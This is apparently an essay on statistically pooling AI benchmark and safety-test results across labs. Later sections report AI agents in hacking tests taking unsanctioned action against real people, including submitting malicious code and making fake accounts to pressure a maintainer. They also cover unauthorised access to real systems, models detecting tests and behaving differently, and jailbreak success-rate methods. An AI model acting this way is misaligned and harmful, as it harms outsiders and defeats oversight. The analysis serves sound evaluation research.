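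If two groups answer different items, the estimates of their abilities and of the items' difficulties are on separate scales. Linking puts them on one scale, usually through items that both groups answered. Suppose two labs use the same protocol but mostly different items. Lab A's model passes 60% of the items only lab A uses, and lab B's model passes 40% of the items only lab B uses, but each passes 50% of the shared items. The models appear equally able, and lab A's other items are easier. If the protocols differ, though, we can't tell from the shared items whether the models are equally able or the difference in protocol has offset a difference in ability.

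Analysts can also link tests through shared test-takers, such as an anchor model. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, a 2025 paper that calibrates subsets of a large item bank separately, uses this approach because the same models can answer every subset, while people can rarely answer that many questions. In AI evaluations, shared models can also reveal a protocol effect.

Shared items can have a different problem, which test designers call differential item functioning: test-takers of equal ability from two groups have different chances of passing the same item. In AI evaluations, the groups can be runs by two testers. Suppose ten of 40 shared items require a web browser and only lab A provides one. An anchor model passes seven of these ten at lab A and one at lab B, and it passes 15 of the other 30 at both, so it scores 55% overall at lab A and 40% at lab B. A single protocol effect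 would wrongly adjust all 40 items, although the labs' results differed on only ten.

Removing those ten items is not always correct. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) searched 42,180 items from school English and mathematics tests for words that predict differential item functioning. Many of the words they found belonged to minor topics the tests were meant to cover, so a flagged item may measure a real difference in a relevant skill. Whether the browser items belong in the comparison depends on whether the target quantity includes browsing.

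Analysts look for differential functioning by comparing each item with the others. If many items function differently, it is hard to tell which could serve as reliable anchors. The comparison also misses a protocol effect that is equal for all items. If lab A's protocol made every item easier by 0.40 in log-odds, no item would stand out, and the whole shift would appear as a difference in ability.

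Some statistical models of test results allow more complicated differences. The two-parameter model multiplies ability by a number for each item, so some items separate strong and weak AI models more sharply than others. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) explains that it still assumes the stronger AI model has the better chance on every item. It therefore couldn't reproduce the change of order on CORE-Bench Hard, even if an analyst treated one task in two scaffolds as two items. LSIRM can, because it gives every AI model and item a position in a shared space and lets the distance between them affect the chance of a pass. But estimating all those positions is hard with data from a few labs with 40 items each.

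### Adding new tests without moving the scale

Labs keep adding items, and recalculating every ability and difficulty each time would change old results. Habba, Itzhak and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Pains*, avoid this with fixed parameter calibration, a standard method in educational testing. Their version gives each model several abilities, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and uses

log-odds of a pass = aᵢ₁θ₁ + aᵢ₂θ₂ + … + dᵢ

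The numbers aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂ and so on measure how strongly item i depends on each ability, and dᵢ is larger for easier items. A group of reference models first answers an initial dataset. Habba and colleagues estimate the item parameters, sort similar items into clusters and keep the most representative item of each cluster as an anchor. To add a new dataset, they estimate the parameters of its items while holding those of the existing anchors fixed. A new model then needs to answer only the anchors, and they use its estimated abilities to predict its score on the full datasets.

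They tested this on results from 395 models on the six datasets of the Open LLM Leaderboard and 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 points on average. The advantage over a random sample of questions was clearest with few anchors. With 25 per dataset on the leaderboard, the predicted model ranking correlated at 0.88 with the true one, compared with 0.82 for random sampling. With 200, the correlations were 0.97 and 0.96. Re-estimating all the parameters at every step did not improve accuracy.

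The method needs many reference models. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, 25 models gave unstable results, and the predictions became reliable only with about 100. Labs that want to pool a few test sets would have to take the item parameters from a large public collection, and they can't do that for secret items.

Anchors also have a limited range. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) keeps an item as an anchor only if at least one reference model passes it in 20% to 80% of attempts. The paper warns that these anchors estimate ability poorly for models much stronger or weaker than the reference models, and it generates new items for those cases. Frontier labs would often need these new items, because their newest models tend to be stronger than any public reference model.

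Fixed parameter calibration has no protocol term. If a lab ran the anchor questions with a better prompt, the method would give the lab's model a higher ability estimate. Linking the lab's protocol to the existing scale would require running some of the reference models on the anchor questions again under that protocol.

### Epoch AI's stitching of benchmarks

The largest working example of linking through overlap uses whole benchmarks instead of items. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine scores from many benchmarks into one scale with the formula

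score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope that controls how quickly scores rise with capability. The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

Two models can get comparable estimates without being tested on the same benchmark. Suppose the slopes are 1, model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark, and model Y scores 50% on a hard one. Model Z scores 50% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one, so the hard benchmark is 1 unit more difficult. X is 1 unit above the difficulty of the easy benchmark, and Y is at the difficulty of the hard one, so X and Y are equally capable.

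The dataset had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible combinations. To ensure enough overlap, Ho and colleagues removed models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Relaxing this rule gave similar estimates overall but more outliers. They also had to choose a zero point and a unit for the scale, so they gave WinoGrande, an older reasoning benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This choice is harmless because it shifts or stretches the whole scale. The split between ability and protocol matters more because it changes which model comes out ahead.

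The formula has no protocol term. Epoch AI's own evaluations use consistent setups, but the results it collects from elsewhere generally don't come from the same scaffold for every model. A protocol shared by all the models on a benchmark becomes part of the benchmark's difficulty and comparisons remain fair, but if each developer uses its own, the effect becomes part of the model's estimated capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the 0.40 protocol gap from the two-lab example would be worth 0.40 capability units. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so a developer with that advantage on every benchmark would appear almost nine months further ahead. The average model had about seven scores, so an advantage on only one benchmark would matter much less.

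When a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest. Epoch AI still does this in the current version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. It says it wants to capture the upper end of each model's abilities. That target is clear, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If a model had a true pass rate of 50% under all five settings tested, with 100 separate items for each, its best score would average about 56%. Models with more test runs therefore get an advantage.

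For 14 of the 59 benchmarks, including Cybench, the index relies on scores that developers reported. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only flattering results, and adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this bias by comparing benchmarks that major developers report with ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, but random splits of the benchmarks could produce the same difference. This comparison could not detect a protocol that helped a developer's models equally on both groups of benchmarks.

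Residuals, the gaps between predicted and actual scores, differ by developer. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which includes images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic concentrates more on code and Google DeepMind more on images. A protocol that suited one developer's models would produce the same pattern. Different setups are a less likely cause for SWE-bench Verified, because Epoch AI runs it under consistent settings. But a shared scaffold can still suit some models better than others, as CORE-Bench Hard shows.

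Part of the problem is that the formula describes each model with a single number. Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham's analysis of nearly the same data, which found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four dimensions, after its predecessor tried to put people and models on the same scale. Most people do almost perfectly on visual puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern, so no single index can rank both groups correctly. Additional dimensions can account for specialised models, but they also make it easier to mistake a developer's unusual protocol for a special skill.

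Two versions of the index can also have different scales. Anthropic uses its own version, and *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an outside summary of the method, reports that Anthropic's data overlap too little with Epoch AI's to compare the scores directly. A day after releasing the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) changed the card's wording to distinguish its version from the public one.

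### How rarely testers overlap

An analyst can estimate a protocol effect directly only where two testers have run the same model on the same benchmark. In the collection of Reuel and colleagues, 98.2% of model-benchmark combinations come from a single party, which leaves about 900 that might allow such an estimate. The 30 organisations form 435 pairs, so each pair would share only about two combinations if the overlap were spread evenly.

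A leaderboard that runs 50 models under one protocol can compare them well even if no one else tests them. Comparison is harder when a developer has tested only its own models. Reports from developers alone make up 15.1% of the results for agentic benchmarks, compared with 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The largest known protocol effects also occur in agentic tests.

Analysts usually can't tell a protocol difference from a real one by reading the protocols. Reuel and colleagues found no token limit for 95.6% of the results and no temperature for 93.9%. In 180 combinations that both the developer and an outside tester had reported, outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to repeat a run, and developers had filled in none. So when an anchor reveals a gap between a developer's result and an outside tester's, the published records rarely show which setting to change.

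### A bias that all testers share

Anchors measure differences between protocols, so they can't reveal an effect that all the protocols share. In the formula, an analyst could subtract 1 from every protocol effect and add 1 to every ability without changing any predicted score. Comparisons between models would also stay the same. But a shared effect matters for judging whether a model can do a dangerous task at all, because every protocol could underestimate the model's ability.

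Weak elicitation is a likely cause of such a bias. Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do, for example by giving it good tools, clear instructions and enough time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* reports that the model scored 33.3% on CORE-Bench Hard with a general-purpose scaffold and 42.2% with CORE-Agent. If two testers had each used a different one of these scaffolds, BIC would merge their scores into an estimate of 37.8%, with a 95% interval from about 28% to 48%, because chance alone could easily produce a gap that size. But the same model scored 77.8% with Claude Code, well above that interval.

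The true size of the model's ability became clear only because someone tried another scaffold. Ten more testers with CORE-Agent would have produced a more precise estimate near 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that Nicholas Carlini contacted the leaderboard's team within about a week of its first results for the model. The team spent three days checking his result and also corrected several grading errors by hand, which raised the score further. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* now describes the benchmark as solved.

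A fused penalty can make the error worse when the question is what a model can do. If two testers elicit the model poorly and a third does it well, the penalty pulls the third score down toward the others. Yet the third score is the most informative, because passing a task under a fair protocol shows that the model can do it.

Testers can also share faulty items. Epoch AI reports that 43% of the problems in the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, had errors. A model that solved every valid problem and failed the rest would have scored 57%, no matter who ran the test. Epoch AI now rescales the old scores so that 57% becomes 100% and 40% becomes 70%. It could do this only because someone had checked the problems, since agreement between testers would not have revealed the errors.

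## Do safety results suit pooling as well as capability results?

Many safety tests look for rare failures, such as a model helping with a kind of dangerous request it almost always refuses. A lab with 100 items may see no failures, so it has a lot to gain from other labs' results.

### What clean results can show

If a model fails each of n independent trials with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is roughly 3/n. Three labs that each saw no failures in 100 trials could cut the bound from about 3% to about 1% by merging their results.

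That works only if the labs' true rates are equal. Otherwise, the merged data put an upper limit only on the average of the three rates. If one lab's true rate were 3% and the other two labs' were zero, three clean results would be about as likely as if all three rates were 1%. A lab could therefore conclude from the merged data only that its own rate is below about 3%, which it already knew.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change someone's beliefs. Suppose a model's failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. By Kaur's formula, 100 clean trials multiply the odds in favour of the lower rate by 1.7, 300 by 4.5 and 500 by 12. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, multiplying the odds by 10 takes about 4,600 clean trials, or 46 labs with 100 each. If the higher rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean trials can't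 double the odds. Pooling a few labs' results can therefore help with failures that happen about 1% of the time, but not with a catastrophic failure that might happen once in a million.

When failures are rare, labs' rates can also differ more in relative terms before merging makes the estimates much worse. Suppose one lab's true failure rate is 2% and two others' are 0.5%, with 100 trials each. Merging cuts the first lab's typical error from 1.4 percentage points to 1.2 and raises the others' only from 0.7 to 0.8. The two rates are 1.4 apart in log-odds. Pass rates of 33% and 67% are the same distance apart, but merging those would make the estimates much worse.

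### Why log-odds fail at zero

No failures in 100 trials means failure odds of zero, which have no finite logarithm. Methods that start from each lab's log-odds therefore can't use the result as it stands, just as they can't use GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench.

The usual correction for zero failures, adding half a failure and half a pass, turns 0 in 100 into an estimated rate of 0.5%, but the approximate 95% interval then extends to 7.4%, about twice the exact upper limit of 3.6%. The estimate also depends on whether the analyst corrects before or after merging labs. Suppose three labs each record 0 failures in 100 trials. Merging first and correcting once gives an estimate of 0.17%. Correcting each lab first gives a total of 1.5 failures in 303 trials, which is still 0.5%, and adding more such labs would not lower it.

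The exact loss for pass/fail data needs no such adjustment. If at least one lab has seen a failure, a fused penalty can raise the estimated failure rates for labs that saw none above zero. If no lab has seen a failure, the estimate is zero at every penalty strength, and only the upper bound on the failure rate is informative.

Analysts can also model the rates directly instead of their log-odds. Tironi and colleagues do this for differences between prompts and between tasks, using beta distributions, which describe how a probability varies. An analyst could do the same for differences between labs. A beta distribution with a mean of 1% and the weight of 100 trials would turn 0 failures in 100 into an estimate of 0.5%, and 9 in 100 into 5%. As with any hierarchical model of only three labs, the analyst would largely have to assume the mean and weight.

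### One lab finds many more failures

Pooling estimates a typical failure rate, but many safety questions concern the worst case. Someone deciding whether to release a model may want to know what a determined attacker could get from it, which an average over easy and hard tests doesn't show.

Suppose labs A and B each find one failure in 100 trials of the same model, and lab C finds nine. Merging the results gives 11 failures in 300 trials, or 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 2.1% to 6.4%. That interval excludes both the 1% that A and B observed and the 9% that C observed. If the three true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur about once in 300 times.

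With the exact loss and a fused penalty on every pair of labs, each unit of λ in effect moves one failure from C to A and another from C to B:

| λ | Labs A and B | Lab C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 2% | 7% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% |
| 2.7 or more | 3.7% | 3.7% |

A weak penalty keeps C visibly different but doubles the estimates for A and B. A strong penalty gives the same result as merging. BIC would leave all three estimates unchanged here, because separating C improves the fit enough to justify a second value. But if C had found five failures instead of nine, BIC would have merged all three labs at 2.3%, even though C's observed rate would have been five times the others'.

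Lab C may have tested harder. If the model fails on 1% of attempts at every item, a lab that makes one attempt per item should see failures on about one item in 100. A lab that tests the same model with ten attempts per item and counts any failure should see failures on nearly ten. C's figure is closer to what a persistent attacker would achieve.

Testers' skill can matter even more than their persistence. In Kaur's example, a testing campaign would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If that campaign fails, the result is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark for a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. Kaur also points out that reproducing a harmful output is strong evidence that a model can produce it, while clean results elsewhere are almost no evidence that it can't.

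But C may also have scored its answers incorrectly. If its automated judge wrongly flagged 8% of harmless answers, C would report about nine failures in 100 even if the true rate were 1%. Someone could check by reading the nine transcripts in an afternoon, which would be more useful than any choice of λ.

### Does a bounded penalty solve this?

Defenders of pooling can reply that a good penalty leaves a large outlier mostly intact. In Duan and Wang's method, for instance, no estimate moves more than λ from the lab's own result. With λ at 2 percentage points, C's estimate falls from 9% to 7%, and A's and B's rise to 2%. With λ at 4 points, C's falls to 5%. Once λ reaches about 5.3 points, all three estimates merge at 3.7%. Hector's penalty stops growing at large distances, so a version of it could leave C's estimate at 9%.

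The reply therefore works for this example if λ is small, or if the penalty stops growing before it reaches C. It works less well for modest outliers. If C had found three failures instead of nine, Duan and Wang's method with λ set to 2 points would have merged all three labs at 1.7%, nearly halving C's rate. A limit of two points is tight for a pass rate of 50% but very loose for a failure rate of 1% or 3%. People would probably have noticed nine failures without any statistical method, but three could be chance or an early sign of a real weakness.

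Reporting the highest rate instead of a pooled one tends to overstate the true rate. If three labs each ran 100 trials and all had a true rate of 1%, the highest observed rate would average about 1.8%. An analyst concerned with the worst case can still treat the highest result as a reason to investigate, and ask that lab to repeat its test on new items.

AISI has published a real case of an outlier that merging would hide, although the outlier is a model rather than a lab. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models. According to its *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the internet in 10 of those runs, a merged rate of 8.2%. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. If these runs are among AISI's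 122, the other models did so in one of the remaining 79, or 1.3%. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

### What counts as a failure?

Testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which they got a model to comply. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write that such rates can be compared if the underlying quantities are worth comparing and each rate measures its quantity accurately. They argue that published comparisons often fail one or both conditions.

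In one published comparison, a method for getting round a model's safeguards had a success rate of 89%, compared with 31% for a rival. The first method generated 392 responses to each harmful request and used the one an automated scorer ranked most harmful, while the rival generated only one. A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the two rates don't show which method is better.

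Chouldechova and colleagues then tried simply repeating requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model. An earlier study had reported that the model complied with 31% of 160 requests when asked once. They sent each of the same requests 50 times at a high temperature, and the model complied with 83% of them at least once. The two studies used different judges, but Chouldechova and colleagues expected the judges to agree on most answers.

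The judge can also create differences of its own. If α is the true attack success rate, the average reported rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α)

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. It misses more successes for one model and raises more false alarms for the other, so the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

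False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because nearly all the answers are harmless. Suppose the true rate is 1% and two labs' judges each catch 90% of real failures. If one judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and the other flags 0.5%, the labs will report 2.9% and 1.4% on average. An analyst can use the judges' error rates to correct for this, but only if those rates are estimated precisely. If the 2% came from checking 200 harmless answers, its uncertainty alone would give the corrected rate a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is more than the true rate.

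False alarms also undermine comparisons of effects. Pooling otherwise suits these comparisons because a lab's general leniency largely cancels out. Suppose a safeguard cuts the true failure rate from 10% to 1%, which divides the odds of failure by 11. With a judge that catches every failure but also flags 2% of harmless answers, the measured rate would fall from 11.8% to 3.0%, which divides the odds by only about 4. Two labs with equally effective safeguards could therefore measure different effects because their judges differ, even on the log-odds scale.

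Safety tests sometimes include requests that aren't clearly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, taken from the study of 160 requests, with OpenAI's usage policy. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and complying with the other two would have been fine. A lab that counts every answer to such requests as a failure will report a high failure rate for a model that is behaving properly.

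Refusal rates are also hard to pool because labs test different models on different requests. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of the requests for forbidden hacking help in OpenAI's own test set, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reports a refusal rate of 85.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 112 malicious computer-use tasks. Two testers who send Astra identical requests could also get different refusal rates, because OpenAI makes the model refuse more requests from accounts that it considers higher risk.

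In tests with many steps, a tester also has to decide where failure begins. After the July incident, AISI studied similar behaviour in 100 simulated hacking challenges, recording how far each of eight models went towards attacking people or projects outside the challenge (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). The five stages ranged from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. All eight models often reached the first stage, but only six ever reached the last.

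GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a rate of 0% at the last stage, so any pooling method would treat them as equal, but their recorded reasoning suggests they held back for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mainly judged the attack harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles. A tester whose simulated environment had fewer obstacles might therefore see failures from GPT-5.5 but none from Opus 5.5.

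Safety results also depend on the form of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the July incident with simulated tools and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, but when they asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. A lab that tested the model's judgement with questions would have found few failures, even though a lab that watched its actions would have found one in every sample.

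The choice of denominator can change a rate by several orders of magnitude. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems, or one in 47,000 transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth in transcripts the scan had missed. AISI's figure for Mythos 5 was about one in five runs of a single difficult challenge. Merging the two would give 12 cases in 141,043, or about one in 12,000, a rate that applies to neither the challenge nor Anthropic's tests.

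### Safeguards on or off

Testers measuring a model's capabilities usually switch off its safeguards. Anthropic says this is standard for hacking evaluations, and AISI describes its own conditions as "deliberately permissive". Capability results from different testers may therefore at least share this setting. In misuse tests, however, testers are partly measuring the safeguards themselves, which developers change often.

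AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers two OpenAI models' attacks on a simulated company network with strong security. AISI disabled the models' safeguards against hacking and warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

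The formula for clean results also works for perfect scores. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 78% for that network under those conditions. They don't measure how often a member of the public could get the same help. OpenAI's refusal score comes closer to measuring that, but it covers whether the model agrees to help, not whether the attack would work. Averaging a 100% success rate with an 8.5% compliance rate would give a number with no useful meaning.

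Even with safeguards off, two tests can give conflicting results. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", while AISI saw the same model break into a hardened network in every completed run. They may have meant different things by "hardened" or given the model different budgets. AISI's successes are better evidence of what the model can do than Irregular's failures, as with the scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard.

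Safeguards can also be "off" in several senses. Järviniemi and colleagues switched off the classifiers, separate programs that detect and block hacking requests, but the models kept whatever caution they had learned in training. A yes/no covariate for safeguards would have the same value for this test as for a test of a model with no refusal training.

### When a model recognises the test

A model may behave differently than in ordinary use if it suspects it is being tested, and this can bias the result in either direction. It may attack a target it believes is simulated because it expects no real harm, and the test will then overestimate the danger. It may also behave especially well if it suspects that its conduct is being tested, in which case the test will underestimate the danger.

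Järviniemi and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs its reasoning included a statement that its tools' results were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and considered in only 2% that its conduct might be under test. Anthropic's later models had much lower attack rates, between 0% and 1%, but suspected such a test far more often, so the researchers can't say how much of the improvement is real.

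Test recognition is less of a problem for capability results. A model that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, but it can't display an ability it lacks, so recognition should mostly lower capability scores. In safety tests, recognition could bias two labs' results in opposite directions, and their average might look reasonable by accident.

Test recognition can also bias every lab's result in the same direction. Suppose a model recognises the test in 80% of runs and behaves perfectly in those, but fails in 5% of the rest. Each of three labs would expect one failure in 100 runs. The interval for a single lab with that result runs from 0.2% to 5.4%, which includes the 5% failure rate that users would face. Merging the three labs' results narrows the interval to between 0.3% and 2.9%, which excludes that rate. Kaur makes the related point that if a model switches to one fixed strategy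 whenever it detects a test, that strategy limits how much all the tests together can reveal.

Keeping only the runs in which the model did not recognise the test would leave each lab in this example with just 20 runs, so pooling them would be valuable. But testers can't observe recognition directly, and their methods of detecting it disagree. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned a possible conduct test in 2% of runs, yet when Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model afterwards about the purpose of the exercise, it identified such a test 45% of the time. An analyst who discarded the suspicious runs would therefore keep 98% of all runs by the first measure and 55% by the second.

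## What data and steps would a sound pooled analysis need?

A pooled analysis needs a record of which model, item, tester and settings produced each outcome. To compare models across labs, it also needs some models or items to appear in more than one tester's data. Public records of AI evaluations are now very large, but they rarely meet both requirements. Joint testing exercises have more overlap, though the testers don't always release the outcomes.

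### What the public records contain

Batzner and colleagues designed their file format, Every Eval Ever, to hold results from any source. Each record covers one run on one model and has five blocks. Four describe who produced the result and whether they developed the model, which model was tested and how the tester accessed it, the settings, and the scores. The fifth, which is optional, gives the outcome of every item in a separate file that can include the prompt, the model's full output, the correct answer and an agent's tool calls.

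Few of the fields are required, because a strict format would exclude most existing results. By May 2026 the database had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models, and these results came from 31 harnesses and formats. The table shows how often some of the fields are filled in, with each format weighted equally.

| Field | Filled |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of samples behind the score | 30% |
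| Platform that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

When each result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown for 98% of results. One website, alphaXiv, supplies 71% of the runs and so largely determines that figure.

For pooling, the missing sample counts are a bigger problem than the missing temperatures. Without the number of items, an analyst can't calculate a standard error, so they can't tell how far a penalty should move the estimate.

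Matching models by name can also cause errors. The database's list of most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet", with 610 runs, and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with 604. An analyst who matched names exactly would miss that these entries may overlap. But treating them as one model could also be wrong, because Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024.

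Reuel and colleagues checked whether published results include the minimum information needed to rerun a test. For ordinary tests, they required only the temperature and the token limit. For agentic tests, they also required the harness, the evaluation plan and the run's limits. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one required field. Every agentic combination lacked both the evaluation plan and the run's limits. Developers' own reports had the widest gaps.

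OpenEval organizes evaluation data by item instead of by run. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the collection and reports that it contains more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. OpenEval stores the original item separately from the exact input the model received, so an analyst can see how a tester changed the prompt.

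In a sample record on OpenEval's website, GPT-4o graded an answer by Gemini 3 Pro against a checklist and gave it 0.78. The record includes the answer, the checklist, the temperature and the token limit, so someone else could grade the same answer with another judge. However, it attaches the contributor's name to the item, not to the response. If two testers had run that item, an analyst would need another way to tell their responses apart.

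OpenEval draws on widely used benchmarks such as MMLU and covers 11 to 252 models per dataset. That is enough to estimate the difficulty of many public items, which labs could then use as anchors. Labs can't use OpenEval to find the difficulty of their own secret hacking or biology questions.

### Tests that several institutions ran together

In October and November 2024, the AI safety institutes of the US, the UK and Singapore tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. Their shared benchmarks included GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports summary scores but no item-level results.

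| Institute | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after debugging | SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% | 77.5% |
| UK | 94.8% | 94.8% | 73.3% |
| US | 96.4% | 96.4% | 82.7% |

The institutes shared their code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the GSM8K gap to token limits and to how each harness extracted the answer from the model's text. A fused penalty applied to the first results would probably have kept Singapore's estimate separate, but it couldn't have shown that the cause was a fixable fault. The SQuAD2.0 gap arose because the US institute had the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving the prompt, so its score measures something somewhat different.

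Having testers run the same items makes the merged score less precise, because the pool then contains fewer different items. Suppose three testers each run 40 items once, with a pass rate of 50% and the correlation of 0.48 that the ClawsBench pilot found between attempts at the same task. The merged score has a standard error of 6.4 percentage points if all three run the same 40 items, compared with 4.6 if they run 120 different ones. But the difference between two testers' scores has a standard error of 8.1 points on shared items and 11.2 on different ones. Shared items are therefore better for measuring protocol effects and separate items for measuring the model, so each tester should run some of both.

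Before OpenAI released o1, the US and UK institutes tested the same models on different items (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). They compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test hacking ability, the US institute used the 40 Cybench puzzles, and the UK institute used 47 other challenges, 32 of them private.

The US results come close to item-level data, since they show how often each model solved each puzzle in ten attempts. o1 solved 18 of the 40 puzzles at least once, and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 14. If an analyst had only the two scores and their standard errors, this 10-point gap would have a standard error of 11 points. But o1 solved every puzzle that any other model solved, so it differed from the newer Claude on only four. Accounting for this overlap cuts the standard error to 4.7 points. The evidence is still weak, because if two equally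 good models differed on four puzzles, the same model would solve all four one time in eight.

The UK institute reported its hacking results mostly by difficulty level, which makes them hard to check. For "cybersecurity apprentice" tasks, the joint report's summary gives both o1 and the best reference model 46%, but its results section gives o1 36%. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, an overview from NIST, the US standards agency that housed the US institute, also gives 36%. There were 13 such tasks, and no whole number of successes out of 13 rounds to 36%. A list of outcomes for each task would resolve the discrepancy.

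If the 36% figure is right, o1 was 10 points ahead of the newer Claude on the US puzzles and 10 points behind it on the UK's apprentice tasks. In log-odds, these leads are less than one standard error apart, so BIC would merge them into a small lead for o1. Chance could explain the disagreement, but so could the choice of tasks. The three puzzles that only o1 solved were all about cryptography, and a merged lead would depend on how much cryptography each institute included.

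In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, and both companies relaxed some safeguards for the exercise. Anthropic also compared OpenAI's models with its own, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. The two sets of tests therefore had many models in common, but they mostly covered different behaviour. OpenAI's covered conflicting instructions, attempts to get round safeguards, made-up answers and scheming, while Anthropic's included flattery, self-preservation and help with misuse.

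Even with shared models, such results aren't comparable if the items favour one side. For one of its test sets, OpenAI replayed conversations that human testers had devised to make particular OpenAI models break their instructions. Items chosen because one company's models failed them will tend to make those models look worse than a rival's. OpenAI warns that the comparison isn't "strict apples-to-apples". Its account presents scores and selected conversations.

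In another exercise, the network of government institutes tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). In the safety half of the later exercise on agents, Singapore ran the main tests on two models, and the other participants annotated the results in their own languages. Those results can therefore show differences between languages or annotators but provide little evidence about differences between testers' harnesses. Seah and colleagues also identify the two models only as A and B, so outsiders cannot use them as anchors to link the results to other tests.

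The hacking half of the exercise is better suited to pooling because its testers shared a baseline. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that three members ran it, including the EU's AI Office.

The network completed its first best-practice guidance in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes advice on making evaluations comparable, both in how models generate answers and how testers score them. If testers follow this advice, future results should need less adjustment.

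### A model that fuses only the effects

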